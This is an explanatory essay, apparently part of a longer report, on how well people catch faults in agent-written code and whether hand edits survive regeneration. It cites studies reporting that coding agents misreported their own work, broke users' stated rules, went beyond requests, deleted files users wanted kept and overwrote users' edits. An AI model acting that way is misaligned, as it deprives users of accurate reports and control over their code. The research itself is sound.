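Software projects offer a way to measure how much the tests miss. Many projects receive changes as pull requests (PRs), which a maintainer reviews before merging them into the shared code. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs with tests for each. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

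A newer benchmark, *FrontierCode* from the company Cognition, builds the maintainers' standards into the grading. Agents make changes to real open-source projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers decide the grade. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

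In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and higher standards than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

These scores are easy to mistake for the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change gets zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise earns credit for the criteria it meets. If p is the share of changes that clear the essential criteria and q is their average credit, the score is

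S = p × q

Since q can't exceed 1, p is at least as large as S. A score of 49.1% could mean that 49.1% of changes were perfect, or that 60% met the essential criteria and earned about 82% of the credit on average. Either way, a reviewer would still find much to object to in the best model's work. Cognition says models have trouble inferring what users want, respecting unstated constraints, and foreseeing a change's long-term effects.

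The criteria cover faults that would affect users as well as conventions of style. Someone who follows StrongDM's rules could fairly object that the conventions matter less if no person will ever read the code, but a later agent still has to be able to change it.

FrontierCode also shows that experts can turn many of their unstated expectations into checks, but the work is slow. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the original benchmark. Everyday checks need less care than a benchmark, and an engineering firm could reuse them across a family of parts. But for a single block with two holes, reading five lines of code would be quicker than writing checks.

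## Do experts find the faults when they inspect generated code?

Five lines of code are quick to read, but that only helps if the reader notices the faults. Anyone who wants experts to edit the code or the visible result is counting on them to notice faults often, while people who argue for automatic checks assume that they don't.

When a program stops with an error, the agent can usually repair it without an expert. The faults that matter here are in programs that run but give plausible but wrong answers, like the factory models that passed their build-and-run check.

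### Structural models with missing pieces

*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts such faults in structural engineering, where they can be dangerous. The researchers had general-purpose models write scripts for OpenSees, an open-source program that calculates the forces in a structure. Each model attempted 20 problems ten times each. The problems were flat frames of columns and beams, like a building seen from the side. A script was correct only if the forces inside the frame matched a reference solution.

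GPT-5.2's scripts ran 51% of the time and were correct 18% of the time. The share of running scripts that gave wrong forces was therefore

1 − 18/51 ≈ 65%

Geng and colleagues show three of the errors on a frame whose three bays (the spaces between neighbouring columns) are three, two and four storeys high. A script for this frame lists the nodes, which are the points where members meet, and then defines each beam or column by the two nodes it joins.

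In one script, a beam ran from the leftmost column to the rightmost, even though the middle bay stops at the second floor. To notice this in the code, an engineer would have to look up both nodes, work out where they are, and remember the height of the middle bay. Another script joined support nodes to each other. The supports are already fixed to the ground, so an engineer should question the purpose of a member between them.

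The last script left out nodes that the frame needed. This is probably the hardest of the three to find by reading, because no line is wrong. The engineer has to know what should be there, and one way is to count. Each line of columns is as tall as the taller bay beside it, so the four lines are 3, 3, 4 and 4 storeys high. With one extra node at the foot of each line, the frame needs

(3 + 1) + (3 + 1) + (4 + 1) + (4 + 1) = 18 nodes

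It also needs 14 columns and 9 beams. An engineer who finds only 17 nodes knows that the model is incomplete before checking any coordinates. A member that joins the wrong two nodes doesn't change the count, but it would show in a drawing of the frame.

The number of faults to find depends on the model. Gemini-3-Pro was correct 79% of the time, and every one of its scripts that ran gave the right forces. Both models failed every time on two commercial packages, SAP2000 and ETABS, but those failures were obvious. One script, for example, used the wrong table name, so SAP2000 could not import it. Geng and colleagues' own system, which first lists the nodes, members and loads and then translates the list into code, was correct in at least 98% of attempts on each package.

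Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. That is good for the structure but makes reviewing harder in one way, because people tend to check less when the last few results were fine.

### What 36 programmers missed

The most direct evidence comes from an October 2026 experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In it, 36 people each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a planted fault in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

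One task was to work out a member's bill from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The planted fault made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. The rate rose with self-rated Python skill, from 16.7% for the six beginners to 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

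Most participants did check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People who took a different route fixed two more faults. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where participants reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five cases, participants misread evidence of the fault.

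Participants were also usually confident when they had failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked matched their results slightly better, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they didn't.

Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants caught the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have revealed the missed faults. But participants who succeeded spent a larger share of the task without typing, which is consistent with more reading and thinking.

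After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51.4% of the silent faults in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but aimed more of their checks at the requirements. The effect of seeing the agent fail may wear off quickly, though. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but only six people were in that group.

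A second reviewer would help less than the averages suggest. If two advanced programmers each found 57% of faults and missed them independently, together they would find

1 − 0.43² ≈ 82%

But some faults are much harder to see than others. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task and only 8% in the hardest task. If each reviewer had an 8% chance of finding a fault, two reviewers would have about a 15% chance.

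The exercises were small, and "advanced" meant comfortable with complex programs. None of the participants had to know how a frame carries load or how much plastic a hole needs around it. The experiment therefore shows that programming skill helps but isn't enough. It doesn't test how well expert users who know the subject, but may not know Python, find faults.

### Judging a short statement about the code

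Reviewers might do better at judging assertions, which are shorter than programs. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and could serve as an automatic check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell right assertions from wrong ones. The 86 Python programmers in the study each judged ten assertions that older OpenAI models had written for short functions.

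One of their examples concerns a function that looks for two numbers in a list that are closer together than some limit. The generated assertion compares pairs of numbers, but a single condition that looks fine, `i != j`, makes it skip any pair with the same value. It should have skipped only the comparison of a number with itself. Two equal numbers are as close as numbers can be, so the assertion would reject a correct answer.

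Programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct. They recognized only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is about what they would achieve by guessing. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment.

If an agent writes 1,000 assertions and 100 of them are wrong, then at these rates a reviewer approves 666 of the 900 right ones and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. About 7% of the 717 approved assertions are still wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the reviewer has rejected 234 correct ones. The reviewer catches only 49 of the 100 errors, which contradicts the anecdotal expectation that a quick look by a programmer removes most of them. People might behave differently when errors are this rare, since the experiment used an even mix of right and wrong assertions.

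This is awkward for supporters of automatic checks too, because they rely on people to approve the checks.

### More attention, and help from other models

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers look harder at code they believe an AI wrote. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. The labels led participants to spend up to 60% longer looking at the more complex passages. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, didn't change. The researchers planted faults to make the files realistic but didn't measure whether anyone found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time was useful.

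Surveys suggest that many people don't read generated code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of 116 respondents said they read every line before running it, and 99.1% said they had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Respondents who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. These answers are self-reported, and respondents can't report bugs they never discovered.

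Another model can review the code before the experts do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by an AI model. The reviews increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. The AI comments drew their attention to particular places in the code, which helps them find a serious fault only if it is in one of those places.

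AI reviewers working alone have a different weakness: they can miss errors that are wrong only by the conventions of a field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude found all five textbook programming errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. For code that broke a field's conventions, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how visible the convention was in the code. One such program scheduled aircraft maintenance when both the flight hours and the number of flights had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. An aircraft engineer would know the rule but would still have to notice that the code used `and`.

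Still, a model will read code that a busy expert never opens. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. One said that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" where the AI had found a possible error in the paper's core data. Another, who had not read all the code, thought an AI reviewer was right about a fault but couldn't be certain. Such a finding gives the expert a good lead, but the expert still has to check it.

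### Approving an agent's commands

The largest experiment on human oversight of coding agents had 1,053 participants, but it tested something narrower than reviewing code. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, such as one that deletes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Paid professional testers worked on a coding task, and researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

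The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic mode, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and let through only six that a person had stopped.

The 13.6% can't be used to estimate the share of modelling faults an engineer would find, because the testers were responding to approval requests in the middle of another task, not inspecting code. The automatic mode doesn't check for modelling faults either. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment, so it wouldn't block a script for drilling a hole in the wrong place.

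There is also reason for caution because Anthropic sells the product, and the testers knew they were in a study and had no project of their own to protect. But the fall over a session is hard to dismiss, and real users show a similar habit, approving 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that people engage more with a proposal about what to build than with yet another request to run a command. The figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, since a user may reject a plan after a change of mind. In the block example, an engineer could more easily catch "measure the 2 cm to the centre of each hole" in a plan than while approving the command that runs the script.

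Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of research that the company published in February 2026, reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News puts the figure at over 40% for people with about 750 sessions of experience, and says that interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have learned where to look. They may also have more reason to interrupt, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask can continue further with a mistake.

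Project teams have also begun to review more of the code that agents write. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. If that developer's check counts as an independent review, agents' code gets more scrutiny than people's; otherwise it gets less.

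### An expert who kept finding faults

Expert review fared better in a ten-week project at the University of Ottawa. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (Amyot, 2026) describes how Claude Code wrote most of a program that turns event logs, such as a hospital's records of what happened to patients, into diagrams of the underlying process in a standard notation called Use Case Maps. Amyot had three decades of experience in the field and had helped write the notation's standard and build its main editor.

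Of Amyot's 317 substantive messages to the agent, 57 (18%) corrected one of its mistakes. Many of these mistakes produced no error message. For example, if the program put a condition in the wrong place, the exported diagram opened normally in the editor but followed the wrong path through the process. Someone who didn't know what the notation meant would not have noticed the mistake.

The corrections were concentrated in a few areas:

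| Subject of the message | Messages | Corrected the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and conditions | 38 | 16 |
| Drawing and layout | 36 | 10 |
| Mining and filtering the logs | 22 | 2 |
| Export to the standard editor | 6 | 5 |

Amyot describes the corrections as drawing on expertise in the notation and the editor. Anyone could probably have seen some of the layout problems, but finding the faults in scenarios and export takes someone who knows how the diagram should behave.

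The 18% is a share of messages, and nobody knows how many faults Amyot missed. The figure may also overstate the agent's errors, because unclear requests may have caused some of the corrections. A language model labelled the messages and Amyot checked a sample, which made Amyot the analyst as well as the developer and the expert.

It is also unclear how much of this Amyot did by reading the code. The transcripts don't fully capture his work outside the chat, and the paper attributes much of it to tests that compared results with hand-calculated answers, or exported a diagram and read it back in to check for changes. The test suite grew from 108 to 691 functions. The project therefore supports the claim that a domain expert finds faults others would miss, but it is weaker evidence that the expert finds them by reading the code.

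The 36 programmers were seeing each problem for the first time and had a few minutes for it, whereas Amyot knew the subject thoroughly and spent about 65 hours with the agent. Most engineers who check a generated part will have more time and knowledge of the problem than the programmers did, but less than Amyot.

### Aids that could help a reviewer

If reviewers miss faults mainly because they don't know where to look, better tools might show them. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to design such tools. Seventeen people who already reviewed AI-written changes attended a first workshop, and seven returned to sketch solutions. They proposed that reviewers first get an overview of the change, then go through the files, and finally examine small pieces of code. The team, which included staff of the software company JetBrains, turned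 the sketches into a prototype.

The researchers tested the prototype by surveying 43 people, who watched an animated demonstration and rated it. The researchers had discarded another 54 responses that appeared to come from AI models. The three steps scored between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, and 63% of respondents expected the tool to reduce their effort. Nobody reviewed any code with the tool, so the study shows which aids practitioners want but not whether those aids would help them find more faults.

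The simplest aid is for the agent to list its assumptions. Workshop participants complained that agents don't reveal their assumptions or the alternatives they considered. For the block, the agent would only need to state that the 2 cm runs to the centre of each hole and that all lengths are in centimetres. The engineer could then decide whether those assumptions are right without first having to find them in the code. Reviewers would probably use such a list, since 14 of the 32 people in the eye-tracking experiment used the prompt printed above the code as a requirement or as background. None of these studies tested whether a list of assumptions improves detection.

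Marking uncertain lines would direct attention to the riskiest ones. The prototype rates a line as risky if people have rarely changed it. This may suit a large program with years of history, but it can't help with code that an agent has just written. The prototype also has an AI "judge" that marks problem areas with red, yellow and green lights. Kaufman and colleagues' findings on written explanations suggest that a green light beside a wrong line could do real harm. Explanations gave programmers no overall benefit. Poor explanations made their judgments less accurate than good ones did, and left them more confident than programmers who had no explanation.

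Coding agents' explanations are usually right, which makes the errors harder to spot. In *Between the Commits* (2026), two AI models scored agents' explanations to a developer of how the code worked. One rated 91.1% of them accurate and the other 89.5%, and a human researcher who checked a sample of the ratings nearly always agreed. At those rates, an engineer who relies on an agent's explanations would be misled about one time in ten.

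Smaller changes were the most popular idea in the survey. The prototype splits a change into chunks, each the smallest set of edits that can go in together without breaking the program. If an agent widened the holes in the block and added a boss, the engineer could review the two separately. This should make it easier to see what each edit does, but people still missed most of the silent faults in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where the programs were single functions, about as small as useful code gets.

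Explanations that can be run have better evidence, although from tests on software. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a system that explains a bug with three kinds of conditions: which inputs trigger it, what goes wrong inside the program, and what the user sees. The conditions about inputs and visible results form a property-based test, which tries a claim on many generated inputs instead of a few chosen examples. The input conditions were accurate 85.7% of the time and the other two kinds about 79%. When run on proposed repairs, the tests rejected more than twice as many wrong ones as the best earlier method. The evaluations covered the conditions' accuracy and their use by other software, but didn't include human reviewers.

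An agent could explain the corrected block in the same way. Suppose it claims that the two holes always stay apart. In Python, with a library called Hypothesis that generates the inputs, the claim could look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(L=st.integers(6, 40), W=st.integers(6, 40))
def test_holes_stay_apart(L, W):
    d, gap = 2, 2
    e = gap + d / 2
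    distance = ((L - 2*e)**2 + (W - 2*e)**2) ** 0.5
    assert distance > d
```

The test tries blocks between 6 and 40 cm in each direction and fails on the smallest, 6 by 6 cm, where the two holes coincide. An engineer who can't read the formula could see the problem in a picture of that block. The engineer would still have to notice if the agent had tested the wrong claim, but a strange-looking block is much easier to object to than a line of Python.

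## Is a fault better fixed by hand or by the agent, and does the fix last?

An engineer who finds a badly placed hole can correct the program by retyping two coordinates in a few seconds, or can tell the agent what is wrong and wait. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from records of software developers at work, which show what the developers chose but not how the same fault would have turned out if they had chosen differently.

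### What developers do with an agent's code

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected logs from developers who agreed to publish them. The September 2026 release covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The researchers replayed every change an agent made to a file, then checked which of the agent's lines remained when the developer made a commit (a saved version in the project's history).

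Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. In the table, "shared" sessions had committed code from both the developer and the agent, while in "agent-only" sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code.

| What happened to the agent's lines | Both kinds of session | Shared | Agent-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| The agent rewrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
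| The developer deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| The developer overwrote them by hand | about 2.7% | about 3.1% | about 2.1% |

I estimated the last row by subtracting the other three from 100%. If it is right, developers deleted about eleven times as many of the agent's lines as they overwrote. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions and found that in 92 of them the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so developers were mostly discarding code rather than retyping it elsewhere.

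Hand edits could still make up a larger share of repairs than of lines changed. Changing an 8 to a 7 in the block program overwrites one line, while an agent that responds to a complaint by rewriting a function may replace fifty. Developers also add plenty of their own code. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports user changes in 59.0% of sessions in the SWE-chat data.

Pull requests show what happens between an agent's first submission and the version a project accepts. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests that involved one of four coding agents, up to August 2025. They compared "core" developers, the fifth with the most experience writing and reviewing a project's changes, with the rest, whom they called "peripheral". Core developers modified 28.3% of the agent pull requests they accepted, compared with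 23.5% for peripheral developers.

Most of the changes were small. Core developers mainly reorganised the code and improved its documentation, while peripheral developers mainly fixed bugs and reorganised code. A few changes were much larger. In one project, Copilot restructured the files in eight commits, and a core developer then made 19 more, which corrected errors and reversed one of Copilot's changes.

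These percentages may be inaccurate because Cynthia and colleagues counted any later commit without an agent's mark as the developer's, although an agent may have helped write it. Their totals also disagree. The method description gives 4,339 modified pull requests, but the results add up to 1,653.

In an earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined pull requests written with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Developers or agents revised 45.1% of the accepted ones, compared with 41.5% of similar pull requests written without an agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half of the revised ones needed a bug fix. Claude was named as a co-author of 34.1% of the revision commits, so many developers were correcting the agent's code with the agent's help.

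### Which faults lead people to take over

Some of the problems developers complain about are not faults in the code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. An episode could have more than one problem.

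| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

A developer can fix faulty code by hand, but that won't stop the agent from breaking the same rule later. If a session contained one of these problems, the next session in the same project did too 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Some projects are harder than others, which may explain part of the difference.

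Only 1,504 of the logged episodes showed how the problem ended. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent noticed and corrected its own mistake in 3.0%. Developers took over more often, in 13.3% of cases, when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove.

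The 5.5% is almost certainly too low because it includes only developers who told the agent they were taking over. If someone corrects a number in an editor without mentioning it, the change doesn't appear in the conversation.

### Whether shared work is cheaper and safer

Sessions in which people and agents both wrote code appear to offer the best value in SWE-chat. The median cost of the AI model was $0.92 per 100 committed lines in these shared sessions and $2.71 in agent-only ones. Shared sessions were also faster, at 5.5 minutes per 100 lines compared with 10.7.

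But the cost calculation favours shared work, because it divides the agent's bill by all the committed lines, including those the developer typed. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines for $1.84 and the developer writes another 100. The cost is then

$1.84 / 200 × 100 = $0.92 per 100 lines

even though the agent's own lines cost twice that. The developer's time doesn't appear in the bill at all, and the measure of time misses any coding before or after the session.

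Baumann and colleagues still found agent-only work more expensive after adjusting for the type of request and project, but that adjustment can't account for every difference between the sessions. A developer may leave the whole job to the agent because it is tedious or unfamiliar, and such a job might have cost more however the developer and agent divided the work.

The security results also leave the cause unclear. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, flagged 0.47 new problems per 1,000 committed lines in code written by agents alone, 0.15 in code written by agents and people together, and 0.12 in code written by people alone. Developers who write part of the code may catch the agent's mistakes, but they may also already be more careful or more experienced. The kind of file matters too, since a single rule about automated build settings produced a third of the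 findings. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to edit the code or leave it to the agent.

### How a hand edit disappears

A correct edit is of little use if the agent removes it the next day. The Honda system shows how this can happen. In the procedure that Ocker and colleagues describe, one call to a language model turns the user's feedback into hints, and another writes the program:

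hints = model(documentation, feedback, earlier code)

new program = model(specification, hints)

Only the first call receives the earlier code, and no step in the procedure reads back a file the user has changed. Even if the first call did receive the edited file, the edit would last only if one of the hints happened to mention it.

Suppose the expert edits the block's program by hand, moving the holes from (2, 8) and (8, 2) to (3, 7) and (7, 3), which leaves 2 cm of plastic between each hole and the nearest edges. Later, the expert types "make the block 14 cm long". The specification still says "2cm away from the closest edge", which the agent first took to mean the distance to the centre of the hole. It would probably do so again and put the holes at (2, 8) and (12, 2), leaving only 1 cm of plastic. The expert might not notice, because the new picture would show a longer block with holes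 in two opposite corners, as expected.

*HiLDe* (2025) is a coding assistant that lets people choose between alternatives at particular points in the generated code. After each choice, the model rewrote the rest of the program, sometimes overwriting choices the user had already made further down. Most participants made those choices again, but some found this too much work and left the code as it was.

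The assistant tried to prevent this by requesting several versions and keeping the one most similar to the existing code. This worked badly when the user had chosen something the model was unlikely to write, because none of the new versions would contain it. Experts' corrections are often of this kind, since they replace what the model was likely to write.

Corrections that users give in words can also be lost. In 4.3% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent lost track of something from earlier in the conversation. For example, it went back to an old interface design or deleted a file the developer had asked it to keep.

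### Changing the existing program

The most obvious remedy is for the agent to change the edited file instead of writing a new one. This keeps the expert's coordinates but may not produce the right part. The table shows what happens to the second hole when the block grows to 14 cm.

| How the block gets longer | Second hole | Plastic between rim and nearest edge | Still in its corner |
|---|---|---|---|
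| The agent writes a new program from the old specification | (12, 2) | 1 cm | Yes |
| The agent changes only the length in the edited file | (7, 3) | 2 cm | No |
| Someone changes L in the version with formulas | (11, 3) | 2 cm | Yes |

The second method preserves the edit but leaves the hole halfway along the side, because the numbers 7 and 3 are right only for a block 10 cm long.

A patch also has to identify the right place in the file. "Replace 10 with 14" is ambiguous in the original program because the line for the box contains two tens. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes formats in which a model replaces a whole block of code or function. These formats are more natural for a model to write than scattered line changes, and they use less text than rewriting the program. But the larger the replaced piece, the more likely it is to contain someone's hand edit.

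Agents often change more than they need to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) uses tests to judge which changes were necessary in 6,724 successful patches to real software. Of the 15,191 pieces of code in those patches, 2,717 (18%) were unnecessary. An unnecessary change may be harmless, but each one risks disturbing a line that an expert has corrected.

Software can limit this by rejecting any patch that changes code outside an agreed area. That area is hard to define for the original block. If the agent may change only the line for the box, it can't move the hole to the new corner, but if it may also change the line with the hole positions, it can overwrite the expert's edit. In the version with formulas, the agent only needs permission to change the value of L.

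### Preventing collisions between two editors

An agent may also overwrite an edit because it is working from an old copy of the file. In the study by Huang and colleagues, an agent changed a file while one developer was editing it. To prevent this, software can record the file's state when the agent reads it and check for changes before the agent saves. If the file has changed, the agent has to read it again.

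This check takes little effort, but it protects the expert's edit only from an agent that hasn't seen it. An agent that has read the new version can still replace it. The check also misses changes that are incompatible even though neither overwrites the other. For example, if the expert moves the holes in the block while the agent uses their old positions to drill a matching plate in another file, the bolts will no longer fit.

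*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that deals with this partly through comments. Each comment gives the author and purpose of a piece of code, and the other agents have instructions to keep it unless their own task requires a change. An expert could write a similar comment above the hole positions, such as "2 cm of plastic between rim and edge". The agent could then see why the numbers matter, but it could still change them.

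A three-way merge goes further by combining the expert's changes with the agent's. Software such as Git compares both versions with the last one they had in common. If the expert changed only the hole positions and the agent changed only the length, the software can keep both. The result is again the 14 cm block with a hole halfway along its side.

If the agent also moved the second hole to (12, 2), the software reports a conflict with the expert's version, which has (7, 3). The right answer is (11, 3), which is in neither version, but the conflict is still useful because someone has to look at the line to resolve it.

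Line-by-line merging can't resolve every conflict. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied agents' pull requests open in the same project at the same time. Nearly 42% of the conflicts they observed were structural, meaning that one side had changed a file the other had deleted, or both had added a file with the same name. An agent that reorganises a project could cause the same kind of conflict for a person editing a file in that project.

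Taking turns avoids most of this. In *AgentRoom* (2026), each agent claims a whole file before working on it, and the main tests produced no conflicts in meaning. An earlier system that merged changes character by character had such conflicts in 5–10% of cases. Both systems involved only agents. When a part fits in one short file, either the expert or the agent has to wait while the other edits it, which is a minor drawback for a change that takes a minute or two.

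Older code generators often use protected regions. STM32CubeMX, for example, writes start-up code for microcontrollers, the small computers that control motors and other devices. Engineers put their own code between special comments, and the generator can keep those sections when it regenerates the file. An AI agent would need software to enforce the same rule, because it may not follow an instruction to leave a region alone.

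Protected regions work well for code that should stay the same when the code around it changes, such as a routine that stops a motor. They work less well for the hole positions. If the expert protects (3, 7) and (7, 3), every regeneration will keep those numbers, even when they are no longer correct.

### Putting the reason where the agent will use it

The expert can make an edit last longer by recording the rule behind it. The rule can be recorded in three places, each of which protects against a different problem.

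A formula in the program, such as `e = gap + d / 2`, lets the engineer set L to 14 without an agent. But if the agent writes a new program from the old specification, the formula is lost.

A clearer line in the specification stays in place when the agent regenerates the code. Writing that line takes longer than editing the coordinates, and the expert has to remember to do it after the part looks right.

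A test reveals when the edit has been lost, though it doesn't preserve it. A test that measures the plastic would fail if the agent put the hole back at (12, 2). The test should be kept where the agent can't access it, as StrongDM's scenarios are.

Using all three gives the best protection, but the same rule then exists in three places, and someone may update only one. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do when written instructions and code disagree. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code used another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI then added a feature to each project.

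The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the information reaches the model. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. An expert's hand edit also reaches the model as tool output, so it has the same low authority.

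Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's settings, instructing the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents stopped rewriting working code, and all the tests passed.

An engineer who corrects the block's program but not its description creates the same kind of disagreement, so the sentence might help. But the experiment mostly covered programming conventions, and agents may treat dimensions differently. For choices about how to store amounts of money, where a mistake would affect the results, Claude Code followed the outdated file less than half the time even without the sentence.

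The sentence giving the code precedence over the file also preserves faults in the code. In all 40 projects the code was right and the file was out of date, but an agent's first draft of a part often departs from a correct specification. A team that regenerates its code from a specification would want the specification to take precedence. Each team has to decide which document takes precedence and make its corrections there.

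### When the agent disagrees with the edit

An agent that sees a hand edit may conclude that the edit is a mistake. UserSWE tested how agents respond to corrections in words, whereas Tan and colleagues tested how they respond when the user changes the code. They gave nine models 200 bug-fixing tasks. Up to three times per task, software inserted a small change near the code the agent was reading, usually with a message presenting the change as the user's.

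The changes looked plausible but were deliberately wrong. Tan and colleagues checked that even the known correct repair would fail with the change in place. On average, the models solved 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks than when they worked alone. The loss was 1.3 points for GPT-5.5, 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

The seven models that received helpful changes solved 75.0% of the tasks, compared with 75.1% without them. The agents could therefore cope with someone else editing the code, and had trouble mainly when the edit conflicted with the task.

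Models had kept the user's wrong code in 63.3% of the cases where they failed a task they had previously solved. The stronger models overrode the user more often. In a smaller sample of runs, GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the last edit 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 80% of the time.

The agent was right to overrule the user in this experiment, but doing so could be harmful when the expert knows something the written task leaves out. The expert's edit to the block conflicts with a literal reading of "2cm away from the closest edge", so an agent that carefully compares the code with the description might "repair" the holes by moving them back to (2, 8) and (8, 2). Tan and colleagues counted solved tasks, not how many helpful edits survived, so their results don't show how often this happens.

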